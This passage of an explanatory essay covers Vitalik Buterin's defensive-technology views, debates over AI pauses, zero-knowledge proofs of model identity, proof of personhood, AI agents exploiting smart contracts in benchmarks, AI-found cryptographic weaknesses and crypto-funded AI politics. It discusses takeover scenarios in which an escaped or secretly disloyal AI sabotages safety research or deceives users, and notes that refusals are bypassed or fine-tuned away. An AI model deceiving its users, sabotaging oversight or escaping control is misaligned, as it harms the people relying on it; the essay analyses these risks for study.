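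He made similar arguments about the other ways an AI might win. He expected software security to favour the defender in the long run, because AI can help programmers find and fix flaws. He also argued that people wouldn't face a superhuman manipulator alone, because each of them could have a personal AI that would only need to be good enough to recognise the manipulator's tricks and point them out.

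In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo copied Buterin's reply to LessWrong so that he could add comments. His main objection was that nobody in the bad ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company wrongly thinks it has. A university or a small company might find the answer later, but by then it would be too late, and the leading AI might have sabotaged the research.

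This is a strong objection to personal AI defenders. If Maria's AI secretly shares the attacker's aims, it will tell her that everything is fine. The objection matters less for air filters, which have no aims of their own, but it still applies if an AI designs them and runs the factories that make them. Buterin's defences depend on people keeping control of some of their own security, whereas in *AI 2027* people give up that control because the AI seems trustworthy and does the work better.

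They also disagree about how large the leading AI's advantage would be. If ten times the computing power makes an AI only slightly more capable, an escaped system that controls 1% of the world's chips could lose to weaker systems that control the rest. If it makes an AI much more capable, or if the escaped system improves its own design in a way nobody else can copy, the weaker systems may be unable to stop it even with the other 99%.

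Buterin thinks that building a well-defended world has a better chance of working than making sure a careful company is the first to build an AI that can easily defeat everyone else. He also thinks that helping one company get far ahead would weaken everyone else's defences against it. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, defended something close to the careful-company approach the following year.

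### The break with the Future of Life Institute

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which still funds itself mostly from the proceeds of his memecoins. He shares FLI's goal of preventing human extinction, but disliked how much the institute had come to rely on political campaigning. He feared that well-funded political action could easily lead to solutions that are "authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends this.

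His doubts about safeguards inside AI models show what he means by "fragile". A company can train a model to refuse to help make a virus, but users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. A government that relied on refusals to prevent a pandemic would therefore be under pressure to ban open models, then to watch who was training new ones. This would give it a lot of power, and one leaked model could still defeat the plan.

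FLI can answer that installing air filters is slow too. Protecting most of the world's buildings could take decades, and a safeguard that stops nine out of ten would-be attackers is useful in the meantime. FLI also has rich opponents in the AI industry, who will probably win if supporters of regulation stay out of politics.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and now runs it, had published a long essay, *Keep the Future Human*, a year earlier. He wants governments to cap the computing power companies can use to train and run AI, and to impose strict liability on developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would still allow powerful AI tools.

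Aguirre and Buterin therefore agree about a lot. Both want liability, would use hardware to limit the most dangerous AI, and prefer tools to independent agents. The main difference is that Buterin worries more about who would control the limits. He is right to worry about that, but his criticism of political action is less convincing. The soft pause would require chip makers, rival governments and international bodies to agree to give up a lot, which seems unlikely without a large political campaign.

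### Should people quit AI companies?

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. By then, other people who feared extinction were asking why anyone who agreed with Coxon would stay.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had given LessWrong a C for its record on Bitcoin, answered in an essay called "Against SURA". SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that safety-minded companies, their employees and even countries must stop working on advanced AI, whatever they expect their rivals to do.

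Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks Plan A is worth trying but will probably fail, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, people fall back on Plan C after Plan A fails. Careful people in the leading companies would then be very useful, but SURA asks them to leave.

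Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C like this:

1. Safety-minded companies get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause. By then there may be only one of them left in front.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

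The lead is valuable because it gives them time. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on the third step, but if its best people resign and the lead shrinks to one month, it gets only one. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replies that building more capable AI also uses up time. If racing brings the dangerous moment forward from 2030 to 2028, the company has gained a few months at the end, but safety researchers everywhere have lost two years. He agrees with Alexander that preparing for Plan A to fail makes sense. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, and he isn't sure of this.

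### Buterin's objections to Plan C

Buterin found the disagreement painful because Alexander had been one of his heroes since he was a teenager. He argued against Alexander using one of Alexander's essays from the 2010s. In it, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for everyone.

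Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon, because any company that believes it is the most responsible one can use the same argument to race ahead, and nearly all of them believe this. He compared Alexander's plan with an aggressively nationalist post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's was much more thoughtful in tone, he wrote, but the two plans were almost identical in practice, since under both, the good people would build powerful AI quickly, before the bad people could.

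If several safety-minded companies followed Plan C, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Buterin also doubted that a company could keep control in such a race, or separate a system's capabilities from its safety properties, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He expected that the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and that the leaders would trust fewer and fewer people.

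Buterin was just as concerned about people outside the United States. He argued that AI companies' plans for sharing their gains focus on their own countries and give nobody else a legally enforceable claim. This helps explain his sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. American companies accuse some of these developers of "distillation attacks", meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones. Buterin has trouble taking that insult seriously, because a country without its own leading AI company may otherwise have to depend on whatever a few foreign firms allow.

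### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied on X within a few days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. He repeated that his first choice was a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the safest companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but argued that this wouldn't mean the better side should surrender. Someone can hate war without asking Ukraine's soldiers to desert, and can want every country to give up its nuclear weapons without asking one to go first.

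Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought these were the wrong comparisons. He asked readers to imagine governing Mexico and discovering that drug cartels were building an army to seize power. In his scenario, a group of citizens is also building an army, and plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would hardly reward the second army.

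The comparisons differ in whether the better side adds to the danger. Ukraine's soldiers are defending people against an invasion that has already started, and if they went home, the invader would win. A safety-minded AI company might lose control of its own system, and its progress can make its rivals hurry. Alexander's analogy fits better if a careful company is much less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, and they would soon build the same thing anyway. Pace's fits better if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because then it hardly matters which company builds it.

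In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI-safety researcher Irving (2026) answered part of the argument by suggesting that a company could stop its own work on more capable AI, move those researchers to safety and to improving existing products, and start again if nobody else stopped. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. Irving complained that Alexander had attacked a much weaker version of the idea, in which a company stops for good with no plan for what comes next.

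Irving's proposal answers Alexander's surrender argument fairly well, since an army can agree to a ceasefire without disbanding. The proposal would still be hard to carry out, because a company would have to decide whether its rivals had really paused, and its investors would press it to start again.

### Buterin's alternative

Buterin wants many organisations to share defensive AI tools, so that none of them has a decisive advantage. For a powerful model that is too dangerous to release, he suggested a "transparent sandbox", with its weights physically split between different countries. If France, India and Brazil each held a third of a model, none of them could run it alone or secretly copy the whole thing, and each could stop it by withdrawing its part. The soft pause also requires several parties to keep agreeing for the AI to run.

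Buterin would add open models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Some of these ideas conflict, because splitting a model between countries prevents anyone from running it alone, while publishing its weights lets anyone with enough chips do so. A sensible version of the programme would release most models and split only the most dangerous, but someone would have to decide which those are, and Buterin distrusts that kind of power.

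His advice to employees who think their work is too dangerous was milder than SURA's. He said they could resign and explain why in public, but could also move to work purely for social benefit or simply leave the field with dignity.

Buterin's argument against Plan C is stronger than his argument for his alternative. He shows that Plan C gives every ambitious company an excuse to race, and that people who will never have a vote in those companies have good reason to resist it. But if superintelligence is less than three years away, which he treats as one of two serious possibilities, there may be too little time to build defences everywhere or negotiate a sandbox. He says he has only medium confidence in his essay and thinks anyone more confident about AI's future is "totally crazy".

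### From essays to grants

The first large d/acc event took place in November 2024 at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in Bangkok. A full day of talks covered biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and technology that connects to the brain. Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields seemed interested in each other's work. He sees crypto users as good early testers for d/acc, because they like trying new technology and often organise events where they live together for weeks.

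Buterin began funding some defensive technology before he had a name for the idea. In 2022 the Indian Covid fund that had received his Shiba Inu coins returned $100 million to him for faster and riskier medical research, and he set up a fund called Balvi to spend it. Balvi has supported work on open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, to spend over several years on open and secure technology, including computer chips, software and biotechnology. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive technology companies.

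These projects need donations because it is hard to make money from something that anyone may copy. Buterin has helped develop quadratic funding, which adds money from a central pool to small donations and favours projects with many supporters. In its simplest form, you add up the square roots of the donations to a project and square the result to get its total funding. A vaccine project would get $10,000 if 100 people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100. In practice the pool is rarely large enough to pay the full amount, so each project gets less.

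Critics complained that this turned funding into a popularity contest, in which useful software that nobody has heard of gets nothing. Buterin's newer method, deep funding, asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. The jurors answer only a small random sample of these questions. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers have the most influence on who gets paid.

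Most of this work would be worth doing even if AI were harmless, because people would still catch flu and criminals would still hack computers. That makes it easier to fund. The parts of d/acc that deal specifically with superintelligence are much less advanced. For example, the soft pause still needs chip makers to build the component and three international bodies to agree to sign.

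## What technical problems do crypto and AI safety share?

Besides donors and founders, crypto and AI safety share a technical problem, which is how to trust a computer when the person who controls it may be lying. A Bitcoin user needs to know that a stranger's payment is valid. An AI company's customer may need to know which model answered her, and a forum may need to know whether its members are human. Cryptographers have built tools for both AI problems, though neither tool needs a blockchain as much as its promoters suggest. AI also threatens crypto through theft, and the thefts give AI-safety researchers some evidence of what AI can do.

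### Proving which model answered

Suppose a regulator tests and approves an AI model, and the company then secretly replaces it with a cheaper one that has weaker safeguards. Customers see only the model's answers, and the company won't publish the model because competitors would copy it.

A zero-knowledge proof could expose the swap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented the idea in the 1980s, long before Bitcoin. For an AI model, it works roughly like this:

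1. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. A customer sends a question. The company runs the model and records every step of the calculation.
3. Software turns the record into a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 5x + 1 but with a huge number of terms. If every step is right, the polynomial satisfies a certain equation for every value of x.
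4. The customer's computer picks a random x and checks the equation there. Random numbers mixed into the polynomial hide the weights.

One check is enough because a false record can satisfy the equation at only a tiny fraction of the possible points. If the polynomial has a billion terms, a company that faked a step could pass the check for at most about a billion values of x. The customer picks from more than 10⁷⁰ values, so the company has essentially no chance of passing.

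This proves that the model with that fingerprint gave that answer to that question, but not that the answer is true, that the model is safe or honest, or that the company isn't running a worse model on other computers. It also helps only if the regulator recorded the same fingerprint during the test.

Proofs also take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. A good graphics chip can run a model of that size over a few pages of text in about a second, so the proof took something like a thousand times as long as the answer. *zkGPT* (Wenjie Qu and colleagues, 2025) got the time below 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 1.3 trillion parameters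 would need about a day per answer on similar hardware.

Spot checks would be much cheaper than proving every answer. If a proof takes a thousand times as much computing as an answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 10% to the computing bill. If a company secretly used the wrong model for 1% of its answers and customers demanded proofs for 500 answers chosen at random, they would have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one swap. The company would have to commit to its answers before it learned which ones customers would check.

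Other methods need less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. Some AI chips can sign a statement of which program they ran, which usually slows them by only a few per cent. Customers then have to trust the chip maker, and researchers with physical access to such machines have broken some of these protections. For international agreements, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors can rerun parts of the process. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less to a rival country's inspectors. None of these methods would detect a data centre that a government had hidden.

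A customer can check the proof on a laptop without a blockchain. The company could lodge the fingerprint with a regulator and a few newspapers so that it couldn't change the fingerprint later. A blockchain is more useful when a smart contract has to act on an AI's answer, such as by paying an insurance claim, because the contract can check a proof but running the model itself would cost too much. Crypto's main contribution has been engineering. Companies that build on Ethereum use these proofs to check thousands of payments at once, and they have paid for a lot of the work that made proofs faster.

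### Proving that an account belongs to a person

AI systems can run thousands of accounts that look human. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman and originally called Worldcoin, tries to give each person one digital identity that a bot can't get:

1. A person looks into the Orb, a camera about the size of a bowling ball, which photographs her irises and turns the pictures into a string of ones and zeros.
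2. Several organisations hold scrambled pieces of everyone's codes. They compare the new code with the old ones without any organisation seeing a whole code, and turn the person away if she has signed up before.
3. If she is new, her phone creates a secret key, and World adds a matching entry to a public list on a blockchain.
4. When she joins a website, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that its key matches some entry on the list, without showing which. It also gives the website a number that is always the same for her on that site and different everywhere else, so she can't open two accounts and the sites can't link her activity.

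The comparison has to be extremely accurate because the system checks each newcomer against everyone who has already joined. If two strangers' codes matched by accident one time in a billion, then once 100 million people had joined, the system would tell nearly 10% of honest newcomers that they already had an account.

The best-known objection is that people can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password. World says the Orb deletes the photographs by default, but users have to take this largely on trust. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi (2022) reported in MIT Technology Review that World's recruiters had collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to get meaningful consent. World has also paid people in its own token for signing up, which puts pressure on the poor. Brazil's data regulator banned these payments in January 2025. Kenya suspended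 the project in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered World to delete data it had collected without valid consent.

Buterin raised a different problem in a 2023 essay on proof of personhood. Outsiders can't check how every Orb was built, so a manufacturer with a hidden back door could create as many fake people as it liked. He also thought people might sell or rent their identities. If a verified account cost $30 on the black market, ten thousand would cost $300,000. That is probably too much for someone selling fake watches but affordable for a government that wants to influence an election.

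Proof of personhood therefore makes it harder to use AI to fake a crowd. Crypto has an unusually direct interest in preventing this. Quadratic funding, for example, favours projects with many supporters, so one person with 100 fake accounts could claim far more money than they should. Proof of personhood does little to stop an AI that has escaped human control, since the AI could pay real people to act for it.

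*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes how governments or other trusted institutions could issue similar identities while keeping users anonymous. These credentials wouldn't need a token, a blockchain or iris scans, and people could choose between several issuers. A passport office already checks that nobody has two passports. World's approach has an advantage for people whose governments are incompetent or hostile, but much of that advantage comes from having an issuer outside the government. The blockchain mainly makes the list harder to tamper with.

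### AI agents and flawed smart contracts

Smart contracts are useful for testing how well AI can hack. Their code is usually public, the blockchain records how much each thief took, and researchers can let an agent attack a private copy without risking anyone's money.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench, published in December 2025, tested AI models on 405 smart contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together succeeded against 207 of them, or 51%. The models' training data might have included accounts of the older attacks, so the results for the 34 contracts attacked after March 2025 are more informative. The three best models together succeeded against 19 of these and took $4.6 million in the simulation.

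In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investor Paradigm introduced EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, repair or exploit 120 known flaws from 40 collections of code. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a repair counts only if the original tests still pass and the attack stops working. The benchmark's creators tested 14 combinations of model and software and concluded that the main obstacle was finding the flaws.

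*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test that June, had a different result. It used 541 real attacks from nine blockchains, and the best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. This supports Wei Dai's worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But the two benchmarks use different code and scoring rules, so they can't settle whether repair is the harder skill.

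Simulated profits can also overstate what a real thief would earn. The best agent in CyberChainBench made $57.4 million across 200 simulated attacks at a cost of $2.39 each, or $478 in total, but every contract in the test had already been robbed. A real thief has to find vulnerable contracts among many that are secure or empty. In 2025, Anthropic gave agents 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and running the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218.

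| Test | What the agents attacked | Simulated takings | Cost of running the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2,849 contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 | $3,476 |
| CyberChainBench, 2026 | 200 contracts that thieves had already robbed | $57.4 million | $478 |

Stronger models have come out since both tests, and the first test's results are probably more out of date. If an agent became twice as good at finding flaws at the same price, a business that had been breaking even would take in twice what it spent.

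### The Binance theft

Hackers may need little of this to steal large sums. In late October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest theft of the year and more than 100 times what the best agent took in CyberChainBench. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

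People disagree about whether to call this an AI attack. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the hackers could have done everything else without AI. An earlier theft supports his argument. The FBI also blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, when AI agents were much less capable.

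The theft is relevant to AI safety even if Segal is right, because an AI tool with access to a company's systems is in effect an insider that may follow a stranger's instructions. Researchers who study how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI can do worry about much the same weakness, and they also consider an AI acting for reasons of its own. But the theft is poor evidence that AI systems can rob an exchange by themselves.

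### Buterin's case for optimism

In September 2026, Buterin rejected the claim that AI hacking would be a disaster for cybersecurity and crypto (Singh, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*). He put a lot of hope in formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program obeys a rule and having a computer check the proof.

A formal proof can show that no possible sequence of withdrawals from a smart contract pays anyone more than they deposited, whereas an ordinary test might try only a thousand withdrawals. Such proofs used to take experts months, so few people wrote them, but AI systems are now very good at writing them. A simple program that people understand checks every step, so people can rely on the proof even if the AI is dishonest.

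Using proofs to check systems is probably the best example of an idea that crypto and AI safety share. AI-safety researchers want to get useful work out of systems they don't trust, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to do this. The method is much easier to apply to a smart contract that holds money than to an AI that gives medical advice, because nobody can write down a precise rule for good advice.

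Even for smart contracts, a proof covers only the rule that someone thought to write, and it usually assumes that the cryptography works. A correct wallet will release the money to anyone who signs with the right key, including a thief who has calculated that key.

### Could AI work out a private key?

Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets rely on elliptic curves. The wallet starts with a fixed point on a curve and repeatedly applies an operation called addition, which gives another point each time. The private key is the number of repetitions, and the public key is the final point. A shortcut lets the wallet compute the public key from the private key in a few hundred steps. Finding the private key from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps using the best published method for ordinary computers. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 10 trillion years.

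Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. If someone found one that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same machine would finish in 18 seconds. A large quantum computer could also do it, but AI might find a method that runs on existing computers.

In early October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying large integers slightly faster than most experts had thought possible. The methods didn't break any wallets, but they made people less sure which other assumed limits would hold. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) quotes Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, telling crypto holders on 7 October to "brace for the possibility" of an AI break "in the worst case in months not years". Some reports left out "worst case" and presented his warning as a prediction.

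Drake called his advice "bunker mode". A standard Bitcoin address contains only a fingerprint of the public key, and the owner reveals the key itself when she first spends from the address. He wanted people to move most of their tokens to new wallets that had never signed a transaction, starting with the largest exchanges. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, explains the procedure:

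1. Keep the tokens at an address that has never sent a payment. A thief would then have to reverse the fingerprint before he could start on the private key.
2. To spend some of them, move all the rest to another new address at the same time, ideally in the same block.
3. Leave bunker mode only when the blockchain supports signatures that AI can't forge.

Wise points out that the first part is old advice, since Satoshi recommended a new key for each transaction in 2008. Many people ignored it. About 6.26 million bitcoins, 31% of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are already visible, according to Glassnode, an analytics firm whose figures Stone reports. At $41,600 a coin, they were worth about $260 billion. Hiding a key also gives only partial protection, because the owner exposes it for a few minutes whenever she makes a payment.

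Yehuda Lindell, who leads cryptography at Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened. Buterin took the risk more seriously but advised people not to rush to new wallets. That was sensible, because people who move their savings in a panic might send them to the wrong address or trust a fake wallet.

Buterin also worried about the new methods meant to replace current cryptography and survive quantum computers. Many of them depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. He thought AI might find weaknesses in these too, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Some alternatives rely only on digital fingerprints, but their signatures are large. The smallest in the main American standard is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern Bitcoin signature,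 and thousands of computers have to store each one.

### What the AI companies found

Events in the next two months supported some of these worries. Around the end of November, Anthropic published research on attacking lattices that had no practical consequences for current systems, but it said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had found problems with some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, but it didn't say that anyone had broken them.

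The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days after that, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, didn't affect the official post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice research.

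Lindell's statement was reasonable in October, but there is now evidence that AI can weaken cryptography people rely on. The public doesn't know whether elliptic curves are among the affected methods. VPNLab.io's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume they are. The article also quotes Britain's cyber agency, which expected exploiting the discovery to remain "the domain of national security". That suggests an attack would be too expensive for ordinary thieves, at least for now.

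In early December, Buterin still thought AI was unlikely to break existing methods completely, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026). He expected some systems to need longer keys, which would make them slower. He described a severe case as a one-time disruption followed by stronger defences.

Whether longer keys would help depends on the attack. If a new attack cut the work of finding a 256-bit key from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, a 384-bit key would restore the old level of safety. But if the work grew only as the sixth power of the key's length, a 256-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ steps to find. Doubling the key's length would then multiply the work by just 64, so developers would have to abandon the cryptographic scheme.

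That change would be especially hard for Bitcoin because nobody is in charge of it, which also protects it from governments. Anthropic and OpenAI can order their staff to change systems, and plan to finish by mid-2027. Nine contributors to Bitcoin's main software have promised draft proposals for new signatures by the end of January 2027, but users must agree to adopt them, and reaching agreement has taken years in the past. Each owner then has to move their own coins. Owners who have died or lost their keys can't, so the community must decide whether to freeze those coins or leave them open to theft.

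### An early gauge of AI hacking

If AI agents became able to hack without much human help, criminals would probably try them on crypto early, because a thief who takes tokens gets paid at once and can usually keep the money. Someone who steals hospital records has to find a buyer, and a bank may reverse a thief's transfers. Everyone can also see how much crypto was stolen, so a sudden rise in thefts from small contracts, which human hackers rarely bother with, would be a useful warning for everyone else.

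Total losses are a much worse measure. The Binance theft alone would outweigh thousands of small ones, and it mostly depended on deceiving people. Thieves seldom reveal whether they used AI. Losses could also stay flat while AI improved quickly, if developers used the same models to fix their contracts first. Contracts are short programs with public code, so an agent that can steal from them may still be unable to break into a power company's systems.

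A lack of thefts is little reassurance that cryptography is secure. A government that could calculate private keys might prefer to keep quiet and read other countries' messages. A thief who took bitcoins from an old, famous wallet would alarm the market and reduce the value of what he had stolen. In this case, the warning came from companies that found and reported the weaknesses, not from any known theft.

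Prices are even easier to misread as evidence of what AI can do. Bitcoin fell from about $59,500 on the morning of 3 December to $40,810 two days later, though nobody had shown that they could forge a signature. During the fall, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers could efficiently do anything a quantum computer can. An OpenAI scientist denied it, but the price kept falling. Bitcoin had already halved from its peak before the warnings, and high interest rates and the popularity of AI shares had been hurting it for months. By 7 December it had recovered to about $47,500, although AI's publicly known ability to attack wallets had not changed.

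## How have crypto money and campaign methods entered AI politics?

Crypto has influenced AI politics mainly through its campaign methods. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily on the 2024 congressional elections, and a year later some of the same strategists and donors set up a super PAC modeled on it for the AI industry. Crypto fortunes have played a smaller role, and the clearest cases of such funding are on the side that wants stricter AI rules.

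### Fairshake's method

Fairshake got most of its money from a few companies. By August 2024, Coinbase had given $50.5 million to super PACs, Ripple $49 million, and Jump Crypto, part of a trading firm, $15 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024). An earlier count, Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*, lists $11 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It also found that four of the eight corporate donors had settled or were facing SEC charges, so they had a lot to gain from friendlier lawmakers.

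The network had a partner committee for each party, so it could help its allies in both Republican and Democratic primaries. Filings suggest that the network spent about $134 million in 2024. Fairshake itself spent $43.1 million supporting and opposing candidates (ProPublica's *Fairshake Independent Expenditures*), the Republican partner spent $56.3 million (Follow the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs*), and the Democratic partner spent $34.5 million (Follow the Crypto's *Protect Progress*). The total is often overstated. A news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu puts it at $200 million, but that is roughly what the network raised, since White reports that Fairshake had $64 million left over for 2026.

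Fairshake spent $10 million of this against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Porter had said little about crypto, but she was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic. One advertisement accused Porter of taking money from executives in banking, oil and drugs, and never mentioned crypto. Few voters cared about crypto, so an advertisement about it would have wasted money, but other politicians would know who had paid for this one. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former Coinbase employee: "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

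Porter lost, as did Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic whom the network spent about $40 million to defeat. In July 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry had wanted for years.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the money. Porter had been trailing her main Democratic rival in the polls. Brown lost by less than four points in Ohio, which Donald Trump won by 11, so the advertisements may have decided the race, but his party's unpopularity in the state could also explain his defeat. Trump had also promised to help crypto. But Fairshake's threat could work even if its advertisements didn't, as long as members of Congress believed that crypto money had ended Brown's career.

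### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future in August 2025, hoping to match Fairshake's success. The group wants Congress to pass a single, light set of AI rules that would override state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, had also worked for Fairshake. Chris Lehane, who had advised Coinbase on political strategy, was by then running global affairs at OpenAI.

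The group copied Fairshake's structure, and its opponents then did the same:

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Friendlier crypto laws | One light national AI law | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Democratic committee | Protect Progress | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican committee | Defend American Jobs | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
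| Largest known sources | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its staff |
| Spending on 2026 races | $154.5 million | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS. The main committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows only $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to its two founders. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. The committee paid out $11 million, including $10 million to other political committees.

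Some of the gap may be money that was only promised, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. The three main committees eventually raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's spending tracker. The page lists $37.6 million in direct spending on 50 races, excluding staff and other overheads.

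Voters also can't easily find out who made the advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the election commission that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose official addresses were mail centres (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

The crypto and AI industries share campaign methods more than they share donors. Coinbase and Ripple, which gave Fairshake $104 million for the 2026 elections, aren't among Leading the Future's main donors. Most of the overlap comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave Fairshake $24 million for the same elections and whose founders gave Leading the Future $50 million. The firm invests in both industries, so there is no good way to decide how much of the founders' $50 million is "crypto money".

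### Public First and Anthropic

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First's party committees. They set up the network to oppose Leading the Future. The network's non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

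Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU (2026)). It barred the non-profit from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that the non-profit was nevertheless sending millions of dollars to super PACs, and that Anthropic was its only publicly known donor.

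Anthropic's condition makes less difference than it seems to. If a non-profit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on policy research, it has $10 million left for elections. If it then receives a $20 million gift that it may spend only on research, it can spend all $30 million on elections. The condition would matter more if the group had no other money, but Carson said it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic's gift.

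Anthropic's employees gave directly to the super PACs. Transformer's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, almost as much from the researcher Peter Lofgren and smaller sums from several colleagues. Anthropic staff gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million this committee had raised by the end of September. The two party committees have spent $26.4 million on races, with $18.5 million on the Democratic side (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and $7.9 million on the Republican side (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*).

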